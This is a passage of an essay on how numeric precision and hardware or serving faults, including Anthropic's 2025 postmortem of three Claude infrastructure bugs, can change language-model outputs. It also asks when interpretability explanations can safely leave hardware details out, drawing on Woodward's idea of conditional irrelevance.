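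Standard training couldn't use this, because it calculates weight changes from equations that don't include the threshold. OpenAI instead used *evolution strategies*, which test random changes to the weights and move towards those that improve the result. The network then recognised handwritten digits with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 92% for the same network with standard training.

A researcher who analysed this network from its equations would wrongly conclude that it was linear. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps makes a similar idealisation by assuming that activations have unlimited digits. OpenAI deliberately scaled the activations into the range where rounding to zero matters, so the result is no reason to expect this kind of hidden computation in ordinary language models. But it does show that the number format can be part of the algorithm. Researchers who leave the format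 out of their analysis can test that assumption, for example by running the network at a different precision.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, while others noticed nothing unusual. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time.

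From 5 August, Anthropic's system misrouted some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers sent many more short requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others. Engineers corrected the routing rules on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on all platforms by 18 September.

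The fault was in sending short requests to servers configured for long text, not in the arithmetic. The chips on those servers may have carried out every instruction correctly. Anthropic doesn't explain why that configuration gave worse answers.

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A change meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which produced the foreign characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. They also added a test for unexpected characters to the checks they run before installing new software.

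The third fault, in the compiler, began with a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 after finding that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Mismatched precision caused the error. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster, so two operations could rank different tokens as the most probable.

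For example, suppose one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.501 in FP32. Another operation then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, where 0.501 rounds to 0.5. The most probable token is dropped, even though the threshold was its own probability.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. A compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

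The fault was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers reduced it to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Running the same code on both kinds of hardware was a controlled experiment, and it separated the fault from anything Claude had learned. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after similar complaints. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and did more of the computation in FP32, which was slightly slower.

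### Why the evaluations missed them

Before installing new software, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries changes on a small group of servers. These checks missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A wrong character in the middle of an answer may not change the final result, so a test that grades only final results may not detect it.

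Rare faults also have little effect on average scores. If misrouting had made Sonnet 4 fail an extra fifth of the misrouted questions on some test, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected. Changing only the hardware settings shifted the MATH500 score of Yuan and colleagues' DeepSeek model by about one point. Even with 16% of requests misrouted, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points. A test that sends its questions straight to the right servers can't detect misrouting.

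Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with what looked like a standard change to the load. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use.

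Horsman and colleagues discuss a similar mistake in physics. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. A badly connected cable had caused the result, so it was evidence about the apparatus and not about relativity. Hardware faults can also mislead interpretability experiments. If an altered activation produces an odd output on one server, repeating the intervention on a second type of chip would help rule out a fault in the first chip.

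### When hardware differences stop mattering

All of these cases show that hardware *can* change an output. The position of every electron in the chip can too, but an explanation that listed them all would be useless. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, proposes a test called *conditional irrelevance* for deciding which details to leave out. Lower-level details can be omitted if they make no further difference once the higher-level facts are fixed. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea and adds that irrelevance can be partial, so that only some details stop mattering.

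For a neural network, let $a$ be the activations of some layer, $y$ the output, and $d$ and $d'$ two hardware states or settings that are both compatible with $a$. The hardware difference is conditionally irrelevant if

$$p(y \mid do(a),\, do(d)) = p(y \mid do(a),\, do(d')).$$

The two settings might be different batch sizes for the rest of the run. Flipping a bit in the memory that stores $a$ isn't a test of this kind, because it changes $a$ too. A transistor lesion isn't one either if it changes the numbers the experimenter is supposed to hold fixed.

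Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware settings for the whole run, so their results show only that hardware matters when nothing else is fixed. To test conditional irrelevance, a researcher could save the activations of layer 12 on one type of GPU and insert them into a run of the same prompt on another. This is an interchange intervention in which the base and the source differ in hardware instead of text. If the output follows the inserted activations regardless of the GPU, the hardware affects the answer only through those activations.

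An ordinary correct answer should pass this test. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a film review and "negative" the remaining 0.1. The scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, almost 18 times the difference between "know" and "have". With layer 12 fixed, changing the batch size for the later layers may change the last digits of the probabilities but almost certainly won't change the chosen word, so an explanation of why the model chose "positive" can leave out the chip.

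In the run that diverged, however, even if the activations of layer 12 are fixed to the last bit, the later layers still have thousands of sums to do, and the order of addition can decide between "know" and "have". The test becomes easier to pass as the researcher fixes later states. Once the final scores are fixed, the order of addition can no longer affect the choice, and a properly working system will choose the word with the highest score.

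The activations explain why "know" and "have" were the leading candidates in both runs, with about 93% of the probability between them, but not why the first run produced "know" and the second "have". The hardware explains that difference, and there may be no concept in layer 12 that accounts for it.

Once the model has written the word, the hardware is mostly irrelevant again. If a researcher put "know" into both runs at that point, the runs would probably agree again until the next near-tie. LLM-42 depends on this. When its check finds a different token, it restores the right one and continues with the fast kernels. Only a small fraction of requests need several corrections.

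In the compiler fault, the hardware could still affect the output with all the activations and probabilities fixed, because the error occurred afterwards, when the system chose a token. One request could have produced the right word while another with identical activations lost it because of the batch size. OpenAI's linear network also fails the test, because even with one layer's activations fixed, the next layer's output depends on whether the chip rounds tiny numbers to zero.

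Even a perfect account of the layers would not fully explain such outputs. An attribution graph made on a working copy of Haiku 3.5 could correctly trace why the model favoured one word, but the user would have seen another.
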